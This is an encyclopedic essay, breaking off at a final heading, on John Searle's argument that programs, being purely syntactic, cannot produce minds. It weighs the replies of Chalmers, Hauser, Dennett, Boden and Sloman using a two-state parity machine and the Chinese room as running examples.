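# Programs and their physical implementations in Searle's argument from syntax to semantics

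## What does Searle's argument say, and what is it to run a program?

The syntax-semantics argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that no computer program can by itself give anything a mind. John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at Berkeley, developed it in the 1980s alongside his Chinese room thought experiment. He reasoned that a program is purely formal, meaning that it specifies how to handle symbols without regard to what they mean. He also held that minds have meaningful thoughts and that form alone never produces meaning, and he concluded that a program alone never produces a mind.

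Much of the criticism concerns what a program is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Margaret Boden, Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers among the critics who answer that a computer running a program is more than syntax, because it is a physical system whose states cause things to happen. If they are right, Searle drew a conclusion about machines from a point he had established only about programs in the abstract. Judging this objection requires a view of what it is for a physical thing to run a program, and of whether the right pattern of causes and effects is enough for a mind.

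### Strong AI and the three premises

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) argues against a thesis that Searle named strong AI, which holds that there is some program such that anything that runs it thereby has a mind. Searle did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. He was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. One such question was whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it.

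According to strong AI, having a mind is nothing more than running the right program, so it makes no difference what the computer is made of. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle imagined a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills. He stressed that if strong AI is true and this computer runs the right program, it *must* have thoughts and feelings. A single possible system that ran the program without having a mind would therefore refute strong AI for that program.

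The same chapter sets out the argument premise by premise. Searle (1990) restated it for readers of *Scientific American* in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, and *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI* (Melnyk, 1996) quotes a third version, from 1991. The three versions differ slightly in wording.

| | 1984 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | "Computer programs are entirely defined by their formal, or syntactical, structure." | "Computer programs are formal (syntactic)." | "Programs are formal (syntactical)." |
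| Premise 2 | "Minds have mental contents; specifically, they have semantic contents." | "Human minds have mental contents (semantics)." | "Minds have contents (semantic contents)." |
| Premise 3 | "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics." | "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics." | "Syntax is not identical with nor sufficient by itself for semantics." |
| Conclusion | "No computer program by itself is sufficient to give a system a mind." | "Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds." | "Programs are not sufficient for nor identical with minds." |

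The premises are numbered here as in Searle's later versions of the argument. In 1984 he began with an additional premise, that brains cause minds, and then listed premise 3 before the other two. The case against strong AI does not use the additional premise. Searle used it to draw other conclusions, such as that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's.

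Most of the rewording is cosmetic, but the change in premise 1 may be substantive. The 1984 sentence is about how we *define* programs, while the later ones are about what programs *are*, and a thing with a purely formal definition can have other properties. For example, the rules of chess define a bishop by its moves, but every physical bishop also has a weight. Searle treated the premises as almost indisputable. In *Can Computers Think?* he presents premise 1 as true by definition, premise 2 as an obvious fact about how minds work, and premise 3 as a conceptual truth.

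Melnyk uses the example of a machine that thinks about Vienna to show how the three premises work together. Suppose that running some program were enough to make a machine think about Vienna. A thought about Vienna has a content (premise 2), so running the program would have to give that content to some state of the machine. But the program supplies only rules that relate states to one another (premise 1), and such rules do not determine what the states are about, or whether they are about anything (premise 3). So running the program is not enough to make the machine think about Vienna.

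### Form, meaning and the Chinese room

In this argument, syntax is the form of symbols and the rules that relate them to one another, regardless of what they mean. Semantics is what symbols or mental states mean or are about. In one of Melnyk's two illustrations of the gap between them, a teacher drills a student in every rule of Russian grammar, using neutral labels such as "Type A Symbol" instead of "noun" and "verb". The student learns to reliably tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but still doesn't know what any of them mean.

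That shows that knowing the syntax is not the same as knowing the semantics. The other illustration answers the objection that the syntax still fixes the meanings, in a way the student can't work out. In first-order predicate logic, a formal system for studying inference, a logician can let a letter stand for one property today and a different property tomorrow without changing the system's rules. Here the meanings themselves change, and not just someone's knowledge of them, while the syntax stays the same.

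Searle's own support for premise 3 is the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass symbols in; he identifies them by shape, follows the rules and passes other symbols out. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions, and the ones going out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has everything that a program for Chinese could supply, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that if he does not come to understand Chinese solely by running the program, neither does any other digital computer solely on that basis, since it only manipulates symbols according to rules, as he did. Manipulating symbols by their form is therefore not sufficient for understanding what they mean. Despite the room's fame, it is unclear how much of the argument depends on it. In 1984 Searle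 described it as a reminder of something that we knew all along, and Melnyk suspects that he may have intended it only as a vivid dramatisation of the three-premise argument.

Searle concluded that nothing could think *just by virtue of* running a program, which is a narrower claim than "computers cannot think". He counted human beings as biological machines, and he left open whether someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He even accepted that brains are digital computers, in the trivial sense that some program describes what they do.

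### A machine with two states

A program, in this dispute, is an abstract specification of states and the rules for moving between them. Melnyk's typical rule is that if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it must go into state S2 and produce output O1. The rule doesn't mention voltages or cogwheels, because physically very different machines must be able to run the same program. A state counts as S1 only because of its place in the whole set of rules.

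One very small program keeps track of whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. The example is a variant of one that Block (1996) uses in *What is Functionalism?* to introduce functionalism, the view that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its causal relations to other mental states, sensory inputs and behaviour. This program is a finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine defined by a list of states, inputs, outputs and transition rules, though this one has no outputs. It has two states, EVEN and ODD, and two inputs, 0 and 1. Input 1 switches the state and input 0 leaves it unchanged.

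| Current state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EVEN | EVEN | ODD |
| ODD | ODD | EVEN |

Each of the four next-state entries is one transition rule. If the machine starts in EVEN and receives 1, 0, 1, it goes to ODD, stays in ODD, and returns to EVEN. This is correct, since it has received two 1s.

Replacing EVEN with A and ODD with B throughout would not change the program. The rules also don't establish that the machine has anything to do with numbers. The same table describes a lamp with a push-button if 1 is a press, 0 is a moment without a press, and the two states are dark and lit. In premise 3, Searle has in mind cases like this, in which one syntax could be about more than one thing.

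A sheet of paper with the table written on it is a physical object and can do things such as reflect light. But it does not go from EVEN to ODD, because the ink stays where it is no matter how many 1s and 0s someone reads aloud.

An electrician can build the machine from an impulse relay, a switch whose contact moves to the other side each time a pulse of current passes through an electromagnet and otherwise stays where it is. We can treat the left position as EVEN and the right position as ODD. A clock divides time into steps, and a step with a pulse counts as a 1, while a step without one counts as a 0. If the contact starts on the left and the relay receives a pulse, no pulse and then a pulse, the contact moves right, stays there and moves back left. A lamp wired to light when the contact is on the right comes on at the first step, stays on during the second and goes out at the third.

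A clerk can do the job too. She has a copy of the table, a board with two squares marked EVEN and ODD, a counter that starts on EVEN, and a tray into which people drop slips marked 0 or 1. For each slip, she finds the right entry in the table and either moves the counter or leaves it where it is. She doesn't need to know that she is keeping track of anything. Alan Turing had the same idea in 1948. His "paper machine" was a set of written instructions for playing chess, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person could follow them without knowing that they had anything to do with chess. Searle in the Chinese room is a clerk of this kind with a much bigger table. If the clerk's board has a pressure switch under the ODD square, so that the weight of the counter closes a circuit, her lamp will turn on and off at the same steps as the electrician's.

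The relay and the clerk are both implementations of the parity machine. An implementation is a physical system that runs a program, and the word also names the relation between the system and the program. Searle usually writes "instantiation". Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, says that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The relay meets this condition because, when we pair its two contact positions with EVEN and ODD, and pulses with 1s, its electromagnet and contact cause exactly the transitions in the table.

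To run a program, a system must match all of the program's transitions, including any that never happen. The run 1, 0, 1 uses every rule except the one for input 0 in state EVEN. Suppose a faulty relay's contact drifts to the right whenever it sits on the left for a step without a pulse. The relay would complete this run correctly, but it would not be a parity machine, because it would move to the wrong side if it received input 0 in state EVEN. That is a counterfactual, a statement of what a system would do in a state or with an input that does not in fact occur. Block includes such counterfactuals in the notion of realising a machine table, and Melnyk likewise requires a match in the transitions "both actual and counterfactual".

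### What the word "program" names

In everyday use, "program" can mean an abstract structure, a text or file that records the structure, or the physical process of running it. Here the abstract structure is the four rules, which are the same whether or not anyone has written them down. The record could be the sheet of paper or a file on a disk, and the physical process could be the relay's contact moving back and forth.

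Philosophers of computing disagree about whether programs are abstract or physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the usual view, that programs are abstract and hardware is concrete, and then an objection by the philosopher James Moor. Moor held that no program is purely abstract, since it is always recorded on something physical, such as a disk or at least a piece of paper. Other writers speak of the "dual nature" of programs, which the encyclopedia explains as a textual form and a mechanical or process-like one. Which of these is called the program matters less for Searle's argument than the fact that a sentence true of one can be false of another.

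The abstract structure cannot switch on the lamp. Searle insists that symbols and programs are "purely abstract notions" and that 0s and 1s as such have no physical, causal properties. The text can help, since a computer behaves differently once it has loaded a file, and the clerk moves her counter as she does because of the ink on her sheet. But for a lamp to be lit exactly when the number of 1s is odd, a running process has to go through the states.

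Premise 1 is easily true of the abstract structure. Whether it is also true of a running machine depends partly on the meaning of "formal", which Searle explains in more than one way. In the 1980 article, he says that "formal" means only that he can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. The relay is formal in that sense too, since a pulse moves the contact because of its current and not because of anything the pulse stands for. In 1990, Searle explains that formal things have no essential physical properties. The relay is hardly formal in that sense, because it has a coil and a contact, and it lights a lamp.

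Searle's beer-can example suggests that strong AI is a thesis about physical systems, and Chalmers takes it that way, as the view that there is some computation such that *any implementation* of it has a mind. Yet Searle ends the 1980 article by complaining that we learn nothing about machines from strong AI, because it is about programs and "programs are not machines". Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, compares several of Searle's formulations. In one, the programmed computer has a mind; in another, the programs are themselves the explanation of the mind; in a third, instantiating a program suffices for intentionality, Searle's term for a mental state's being about something. Critics think Searle equivocates, while he insists that he meant implemented programs all along. They disagree about whether premise 1 is true of the abstract structure, the text or the running process, and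 about which of these strong AI is a thesis about.

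## Where is the argument said to confuse a program with its running?

Chalmers published the shortest statement of the implementation objection in 1993, in the paper that explains implementation as a match between causal and formal structure. He wrote that the syntax-semantics argument "equivocates between programs and implementations of those programs". A program is a syntactic object, but a computer running it is a physical system whose circuits and voltages affect one another much as neurons do. If the machine has thoughts, it has them because of these physical interactions, whereas premise 1 is about the program.

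Chalmers admits that this does not explain how a running program comes to mean anything. He calls that a substantial question, but points out that it also arises about brains. He thinks brains have meaningful states because of their causal organisation and their causal relations to other things, in which case a machine with the right organisation and relations would have them too. The charge of equivocation doesn't depend on that view, so someone who is sure that no machine could ever think can still agree that Searle's three premises fail to prove it.

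The point predates 1993. Boden made it in 1988, in an argument about what it is to carry out instructions, and the earliest critic whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with it is Cole (1984), in *Thought and thought experiments*. The thought experiment that the encyclopedia reports from Cole is about a related matter, the difference between parts and wholes. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious, and aware of squirting neurotransmitters at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that they jointly produce someone who understands English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, that would not show that the person they make up doesn't understand English. This helps the implementation objection by suggesting that the running system might understand something that the clerk inside it does not, but it takes a further step to show a fault in premise 1.

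### Two readings of the same premises

In chapter 9 of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) developed the charge and anticipated a way of resisting it. The result is a dilemma for Searle, because "program" must have the same meaning throughout the argument, and how well each premise holds up depends on that meaning.

| | "Program" means the abstract structure | "Program" means the running system |
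|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: programs are formal | True | False, unless "formal" has a looser sense |
| Premise 2: minds have contents | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Premise 3: syntax does not suffice for semantics | Plausible | Plausible for symbols and rules, but in need of a new defence if "syntax" includes causal processes |
| Conclusion | Follows, but strong AI never denied it | Would refute strong AI, but does not follow without more argument |

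Premise 1 is true of the parity machine's four rules, considered as an abstract structure, and premise 3 is plausible. So these rules do not amount to a mind, and neither do the rules of any larger program. Supporters of strong AI never thought otherwise. If the abstract structure were enough, a mind would exist for every suitable program that anyone could in principle write, even if no machine ever ran it. Chalmers, who defends strong AI, grants that "no mere program is a candidate for possession of a mind".

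The relay is a physical thing, so it is not formal in the strict sense. Searle might reply that it is formal in a looser sense, because the pattern of pulses and positions determines everything it does as a parity machine. Chalmers answers that this looser sense keeps premise 1 defensible but weakens premise 3. People find premise 3 convincing when they think about symbols on a page or a logician's letters, which sit there until someone gives them a meaning. It is much less clear that a causal process cannot support a mind merely because someone can specify it formally.

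The dilemma shows that Searle's argument lacks a premise about what a physical system gains or fails to gain by running a program, but it doesn't show that strong AI is true.

### The argument in logical notation

Hauser reached a similar verdict by writing the argument out in symbols. Let P stand for being a program of the kind that supposedly suffices for a mind, F for being formal, M for being a mind and S for having semantics. The simplest rendering is this:

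- Premise 1: ∀x(Px → Fx). Every such program is formal.
- Premise 2: ∀x(Mx → Sx). Every mind has semantics.
- Premise 3: ¬∀x(Fx → Sx). Not everything formal has semantics.
- Conclusion: ¬∀x(Px → Mx). Not every such program is a mind.

The argument in this form is invalid. Premise 3 is true if even one formal thing lacks semantics, and the uninterpreted systems that logicians teach are examples. But the programs in question could still all be among the formal things that have semantics.

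Hauser also tries stating the argument in terms of properties and necessity. Premise 1 becomes the claim that P is a formal property. Premise 2 becomes □∀x(Mx → Sx), which means that necessarily, every mind has semantics. Premise 3 becomes the claim that ¬□∀x(Gx → Sx) for every formal property G, so having a formal property never guarantees having semantics. This version is valid. Since P is a formal property, premise 3 implies that something could have P and lack semantics. By premise 2, that thing would not be a mind, so having P does not guarantee being a mind.

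But P now has to be the property of *running* the program, because nobody supposes that a diskette storing the program thinks. Hauser denies that running is a formal property. A copy of a program on a disk and a run of that program have the same syntax, which is why they count as instances of the same program. Only one of them is running, so running must involve something besides syntax, which Hauser calls dynamism.

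He is right that running a program involves more than syntax, but it doesn't follow that what running adds has anything to do with meaning. Connecting the relay to a battery makes it operate, but doesn't make its positions about numbers. Searle could therefore replace premise 3 with the stronger claim that form is not enough for meaning even when a program is running.

The Chinese room is the natural support for the bolder claim that running a program does not suffice for semantics, because the man in the room does run the program. But Hauser points out that if the room establishes this claim, Searle's conclusion follows from it and premise 2 alone, which makes premises 1 and 3 unnecessary. Searle would escape the dilemma, but only by making his argument depend on a thought experiment that he had described as a mere reminder.

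Whether Searle himself made the slip depends on the passage. A sentence from 1992, quoted by Shaffer (2009), fits the charge very well. Searle wrote that it follows immediately that "the program itself cannot constitute the mind", because programs have a purely formal definition and minds have contents. A supporter of strong AI can accept all of that. But in a 2010 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Searle concluded that even implementing a program is not enough on its own to give a system consciousness or intentionality. Chalmers also words the conclusion this way when he restates the 1984 argument, although Searle's 1984 sentence does not mention implementing. Chalmers's wording is fair to what Searle wanted to prove, but it also makes the gap easy to see, since "implementing" appears in the conclusion but not in any of the premises.

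### Recipes and cakes

Chalmers supports the charge with a parody that follows the order of Searle's premises: recipes are syntactic; cakes are crumbly; syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness; therefore, implementing a recipe is insufficient for a cake. The conclusion is false. According to Chalmers, the mistake is to confuse the recipe, which is a syntactic object, with the physical cake made from it. A recipe implicitly specifies a class of physical systems that count as implementing it, and these are crumbly although the recipe is not. A program likewise specifies a class of physical systems, and he holds that these can have minds although the program cannot.

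The comparison is weak in one respect, because a program, unlike a recipe, lists no ingredients. A shortbread recipe lists sugar, butter and flour, and shortbread is crumbly largely because of the butter and flour. Searle (1990) says that formal programs "can be implemented in any sort of substance at all", provided that the substance can carry the program.

Suppose the recipe, like a program, did not specify its materials. It would say only to mix one part A, two parts B and three parts C, then apply D until the mixture hardens. Sugar, butter, flour and heat would produce shortbread, while cement, sand, gravel and water would produce concrete. Implementing this recipe is therefore not sufficient to produce something crumbly, so the parody's conclusion is no longer absurd.

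A defender of Searle can also deny that ordinary recipes are syntactic. A recipe leads to shortbread only because the cook knows what "flour" means, so the result depends on more than the recipe's form. If that is right, the parody starts from a false premise, and its silly conclusion is no evidence against Searle's reasoning.

The logical point holds despite both complaints, because we can make a parody that involves no ingredients. We can define a toggle as anything that changes state whenever it receives a 1 and otherwise stays as it is. The parody's premises are that the parity program is syntactic, that toggles change state, and that syntax is not sufficient for changing state, since a table of rules left on a desk never changes. Its conclusion is that implementing the parity program is not sufficient for being a toggle. The premises are as good as Searle's, but the conclusion is false,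 because everything that runs the parity program is a toggle. The materials cannot be what makes it false, since the electrician's relay and the clerk with her counter have hardly any in common.

The missing ingredients limit how much the parody can support strong AI. Running the parity program guarantees a toggle, because being a toggle depends only on which states lead to which, but no program guarantees crumbliness, which depends on what a thing is made of. Thinking about Vienna might be like either. Searle would say it is like crumbliness, since he compared simulated minds to simulated rainstorms, which don't get anyone wet. The parodies give him no reason to abandon that view, but they do show that he can't establish it just by observing that programs are formal.

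### Dennett's program on the shelf

Some years before Chalmers, *Fast Thinking* (Dennett 1987) made the same distinction between a program and its running, but did not accuse Searle of overlooking it. Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, and cannot even add 2 and 2. In that sense it is obvious, and irrelevant, that no program by itself could produce a mind. He suspects that some of Searle's readers are so confident of Searle's conclusion because they have confused it with this truism. He assumes that Searle himself is "utterly unconfused" and means that no running, material embodiment of a program could produce mental phenomena purely in virtue of embodying that program.

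Dennett then restates Searle's view as a claim about reprogramming. If any material object lacks the power to cause mental phenomena, you cannot give it that power simply by programming it, which Dennett describes as "reorganizing the conditional dependencies of the transitions between its states".

If the electrician adds a spring that pulls the relay's contact back to the left at every step without a pulse, the relay will follow a different table. The inputs 1, 0, 1, which used to leave the lamp dark, will now leave it lit. She has changed what the relay does by changing which states follow which. Nobody would deny that reorganisation can give an object new powers of this sort. Searle has to hold that no reorganisation, however intricate, could add the power to cause a mind, while Dennett holds that such reorganisation is "precisely what could give something a mind". Put this way, Searle's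 claim may still be true, but it no longer seems to follow from the definition of a program.

Dennett accepts none of Searle's three premises as it stands. He allows that premise 3 may hold for a program that is not running. But he thinks the right program, running on a machine fast enough to deal with the world in real time, is sufficient for derived intentionality, and "that is the only kind of semantics there is". Searle thinks words have derived intentionality, meaning that they are about things only because people interpret them, whereas thoughts are about things intrinsically. Dennett rejects this distinction because he thinks nothing has intrinsic intentionality, and so he also rejects premise 2 as Searle means it.

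Searle could agree that a running program has derived intentionality, since a shopping list has it too. He denies that the program has the kind he thinks people have, and Dennett's reply works only for readers who are willing to deny that they have that kind themselves. Chalmers's charge of equivocation requires less of readers, because he can make it without disputing premise 2.

Dennett questions premise 1 by citing legal disputes from the 1980s over whether two programs that do the same things in the world but differ syntactically are the same program, and whether an inventor could patent a program or only copyright it. He reasons that if the details of a program's embodiment are essential to it, then it isn't purely formal. The lawsuits are weak evidence against Searle, who can reply that he is talking about the abstract structure, whatever the courts choose to protect. Dennett's next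 point is stronger. He thinks that unless something about the embodiment is fixed, such as the machine language in which the program is ultimately written, there isn't even any syntax, only a pattern of marks "as inert as wallpaper". If he is right, a purely formal program is less than Searle needs for premise 1, because marks become instructions only in relation to some machine that can carry them out.

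Dennett regards the whole argument about syntax as a distraction. He thinks Searle's real concern is consciousness, and that Searle has confused the claim that syntax cannot yield meaning with the claim that it cannot yield *awareness* of meaning. Chalmers also thinks consciousness is the underlying issue, and he is much more sympathetic to the idea that it poses a special problem. But he doesn't think the problem favours brains over programs, since it isn't obvious why either running a program or the firing of neurons should produce conscious experience. If premise 3 seems compelling because it is hard to see how voltages could add up to an experience of understanding, the same difficulty arises for neurons, which Searle agrees do produce one.

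### The actor and the role

Searle argues against the idea that a machine could have a mind purely in virtue of the program it runs. *To Think or Not to Think* (Rapaport 1988), a review of Searle's 1984 book, helps clarify "in virtue of" by distinguishing Hamlet, the actor Laurence Olivier, and Olivier-playing-Hamlet. Hamlet corresponds to an abstraction, Olivier to the device that implements it, and Olivier-playing-Hamlet to the abstraction as implemented. In our case, these are the parity program, the relay, and the relay's running of the program.

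According to Rapaport, only the device causes anything in the ordinary physical sense. When Hamlet stabs Polonius on stage, Olivier's arm moves the sword. We can say that Olivier-playing-Hamlet moved it, but only because Olivier was playing Hamlet and moved his arm. By the same reasoning, the coil and the contact light the lamp, and the running program lights it only in a secondary sense.

Chalmers credits implementations with "causal heft", but Searle can reply that all of it belongs to the hardware, which would have had a coil and a contact whatever program it ran. The critics then need to explain why the hardware's effects should count as effects of running the program. Their best answer is that the program specifies how the parts depend on one another, and that the lamp lights at the right steps because the parts do depend on one another that way. Searle cannot dismiss causal heft as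 irrelevant, however, since he holds that a brain has a mind because of its causal powers.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) argues that believers in strong AI confuse the program with the machine. According to the paper, these believers notice that a computational description fits a physical system and conclude that the computation itself could produce a mind. Bishop and Nasuto use Alexander Lerchner's term "abstraction fallacy" for the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as if it were an intrinsic physical process. They compare the description to a map and the physical process to the territory, and they count Searle among those who saw the difference early.

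Chalmers agrees with Bishop and Nasuto that an abstract structure is different from a physical process. They disagree about what it means to say that the process runs a program. For Chalmers, this is a claim about how the system's states cause one another, and it is true or false regardless of who is observing. Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone must first decide what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to match its states with the program's, and that the physical facts do not settle these choices. If they are right, running a program is not a physical property of the machine, so appealing to the machine's causes and effects will not help strong AI. This argument is separate from Searle's three premises and needs its own defence.

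## Does carrying out instructions give a program's symbols any meaning?

Chalmers's charge of equivocation leaves open how a running program could come to mean anything. Five years earlier, Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science, had proposed the beginning of an answer in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988). She rejects two of Searle's claims. The first is that computational theories can't help us understand mental processes because they are purely formal. The second is that computer hardware, unlike the protein in our neurons, obviously lacks the causal powers to produce a mind.

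Boden argues that Searle is mistaken to treat a program as pure syntax. A logician can invent a language and study its structure without asking what any of it is about, but a program is a set of instructions that make a machine do things when it runs them. She thinks these effects are part of the nature of a program. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concludes that they give any program "a toehold in semantics". She adds that this semantics is causal and not denotational. Causal semantics concerns what an instruction brings about, whereas denotational semantics concerns what a symbol stands for, such as the city that "Vienna" names.

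Boden's objection is bolder than Chalmers's because she denies premise 1 itself. But an abstract structure has no effects, and the effects she calls inherent in a program depend on a machine that responds to it. Her argument is therefore better understood as a claim about symbols inside a running machine, and the man in the Chinese room is such a machine.

### The English reply

Searle's man understands no Chinese, but he has to understand English to follow the rule book. Boden bases what she calls the English reply on this fact, in a passage that philosophy students are asked to explain in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*. She also applies the reply to a variant in which Searle sits inside a robot and controls it by following rules. She points out that if he couldn't read English, the robot would never get its bean sprouts into the wok. She infers that running a program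 always involves understanding at least the rule book, whether a person or a machine runs it.

The man could forget 99 per cent of his English vocabulary, including "restaurant" and "chlorophyll", and still do the job. He may need "find", "compare", "two" and "triangular", though he could understand them much less fully than Searle does. He must understand conditional sentences if a rule tells him to give out one shape whenever he sees another. He probably also needs some way of expressing negation and the order of events, and he needs grammatical terms if the rules analyse the Chinese sentences. Boden holds that this fragment of English is equivalent to the programming language understood by a computer that gives the same answers.

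The man still understands no Chinese, and Boden doesn't claim otherwise. She compares the computer's grasp of its program with his understanding of English. If the comparison is sound, it contradicts Searle's claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a computer's understanding is not partial but "zero". Searle did allow that understanding comes in degrees, and gave his own poor German as an example. Chrisley, in *Weak Strong AI*, uses the English reply to defend the modest thesis that a computer can achieve *some* understanding solely by running a program, which is far less than having a mind.

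One problem with the comparison is that the man already knew English before he ran the program. Similarly, a processor's engineers, rather than any program, gave it the ability to respond to instructions. Understanding of this kind seems to be something a system needs before it can run a program, rather than something it gains by running one. Boden could reply that the order doesn't matter, because if nothing can run a program without understanding instructions, then everything that runs a program understands something.

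But some things run programs without any instructions. The clerk with her counter consults a table, but the electrician's relay runs the same program without one. Each pulse to the relay is an input and not part of the program, even if someone calls it an instruction to change over. So if carrying out instructions involves understanding, that understanding comes with one way of running a program, in which the machine stores the instructions and responds to them one by one, as most computers do. Strong AI is a thesis about *everything* that runs the right program, so the English reply does not cover all the cases it needs to.

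It is also unclear whether even a stored-program computer resembles the man closely enough. He reads an instruction, understands it and then carries it out, and he could refuse. Nothing inside a computer reads in this sense. Boden answers with a theory of what the man's own understanding consists of. Following computational psychologists, she suggests that "words, clauses, and sentences can be seen as mini-programs", because the words of a language we know set off mental activity. On her view, learning a language means setting up causal connections between words and the world, such as between "cat" and the thing on the mat, and also connections between words and the many processes, hidden from introspection, by which we interpret them. If she is right, the man's understanding of a rule consists in responding to it in the right ways, rather than coming before his response. The comparison with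 a machine then looks much better. Her answer depends on procedural semantics, the theory that an expression's meaning is the procedure it sets off in whoever, or whatever, understands it.

### What the brain's chemistry does

Searle would object that causal connections produce understanding only in a system with the right causal powers, and that we know of these powers only in brains. Boden replies that nobody understands intentionality well enough to rest much on such an argument. Neurons seem more suitable than silicon only because we already know that brains think. In the same way, no one could have told by looking at a leaf that it makes sugar out of light, air and water. To the extent that scientists do understand how brains support minds, she says, what matters for psychology is "the information-bearing functions grounded in" the biochemistry, rather than the biochemistry as such.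 For example, some cells in the visual system fire when there is an edge. Psychologists are interested in that response, which a different chemistry could also produce.

*Robot Intentionality II*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, argues that what a thing can do depends on its structure at least as much as on its material. For example, cubes made of the same material as billiard balls would ruin the game. This is true, but material matters too, since balls of wet clay would also ruin the game. Boden gives good reason to doubt that silicon is *obviously* unsuitable, but doesn't show that it is suitable. Carrying information isn't enough for understanding either, since a tree's rings carry information about its age without understanding it.

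Another of Boden's criticisms is hard to reconcile with her English reply. She calls it a category mistake to say that the robot's "brain" understands English, because the one who understands is the person, and the brain is only the causal basis of that understanding. By the same reasoning, it should also be a mistake to say that a processor understands its programming language. Whatever the processor does with its instructions must be less than what a person does with English.

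### Copying cell 5 to cell 9

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who, like Boden, worked at the University of Sussex, had already tried to say what this more modest thing is. In 1985 Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, defined two simple relations between a symbol and a system that uses it:

- A symbol denotes an action to a system if it makes the system do that action.
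- A symbol refers to an object for a system if it makes the system's activities relate to or involve that object.

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding a pattern of 1s and 0s. The instruction "copy the contents of cell 5 to cell 9" is itself a pattern, and we can suppose it has three parts: a code for copying, the number 5 and the number 9. When the instruction reaches the processor, the code switches on the circuits that copy, the 5 connects them to cell 5, and the 9 connects them to cell 9. The pattern in cell 5 then also appears in cell 9. By Sloman's definitions, for this machine the code denotes copying, and the two numbers refer to two of its cells.

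Each part of the instruction makes its own contribution. If we replace the 9 with a 7, the pattern goes to cell 7, and if we swap the 5 and the 9, a pattern goes from cell 9 to cell 5. Another instruction might make the machine skip a step if cells 5 and 9 hold the same pattern. Sloman counts this condition as a primitive question because the machine's next step depends on the answer. He also thinks that a pattern can refer to a number for the machine if the machine uses it for counting and adding. He compares this to a young child's grasp of number words, which the child at first knows only as a memorised sequence for use in counting.

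Suppose the programmer uses cell 5 to record how many customers are in a restaurant in Vienna, and it holds the number 38. After the machine carries out the instruction, cell 9 also holds 38. The machine would have done the same if 38 had been a temperature or the number on a footballer's shirt. Its activity involves two cells and a pattern, but no customers. So by Sloman's definition, the instruction refers to the customers for the programmer but not for the machine.

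### Does a symbol mean what it makes happen?

In a player piano, a hole in a roll of paper makes the piano play middle C. By Sloman's definition, the hole denotes, for the piano, playing middle C, yet hardly anyone would say that the piano understands the roll. Sloman can reply that one condition isn't enough for understanding. He lists many, such as the ability to compare symbols, act on conditions, draw inferences and correct errors, and says that people, animals and machines satisfy different subsets of them. A piano satisfies very few and an ordinary computer satisfies more. He thinks it is pointless to ask which subset amounts to *real* understanding. But his reply means that causing an action does little by itself to give a symbol the kind of meaning that interests Searle.

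Mistakes are a harder problem for Sloman's definition, because a machine could never get an instruction wrong if the instruction meant whatever it caused. Suppose that a computer has a faulty wire, so that whenever an instruction has cell 9 as its destination, the pattern goes to cell 8. The programmer will say that the machine carries out the instruction wrongly. But under Sloman's definition, the instruction denotes copying to cell 8 for this machine, so the machine carries it out correctly.

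According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher John Haugeland argued in 2002 that we can make sense of a computer as *executing* a program only if we take its processor to be "responding to the program prescriptions as meaningful". A processor executes commands in accordance with their specifications, which leaves room for mistakes. The faulty computer made a mistake because its instruction prescribed cell 9. A row of falling dominoes executes nothing, because there is nothing the dominoes are supposed to do. Haugeland concluded that, in a sense, a processor must intrinsically understand the commands it executes, so symbols for operations have meaning to the system itself.

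Haugeland is right that to describe something as executing a program is to apply a standard of right and wrong to it, but that standard need not be the processor's own. An engineer could trace every voltage in the faulty computer without finding an event that was a mistake in itself. The event counts as a mistake because the designers intended something else, and if the standard comes from them, so does the meaning. Searle would say that such an instruction has only derived intentionality, like a shopping list. Many of Searle's other critics don't need Haugeland's conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, they can agree that computers understand nothing about syntax, and the characters in a program are sometimes just switches that turn a dot on the screen red or make a car change gear.

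The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a system's history could provide a standard that does not depend on its designers. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, since we do the adding and use them as tools. But he held that natural selection and learning can produce states with genuine content. A machine could apparently have such states if it acquired them by learning, but they would result from that learning and not simply from carrying out instructions.

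Boden's opponents can therefore accept her point that symbols in a running machine have effects. Boyle, in *Projected Meaning, Grounded Meaning and Intrinsic Meaning*, even agrees that the difference between symbols that have meaning in themselves and symbols onto which we project it is causal. He says it depends on how the symbols bring about physical change, and he counts mental representations as the first kind and those in computers as the second. To answer him, Boden would have to show that a computer's symbols have the right *kind* of effects.

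### From memory cells to Vienna

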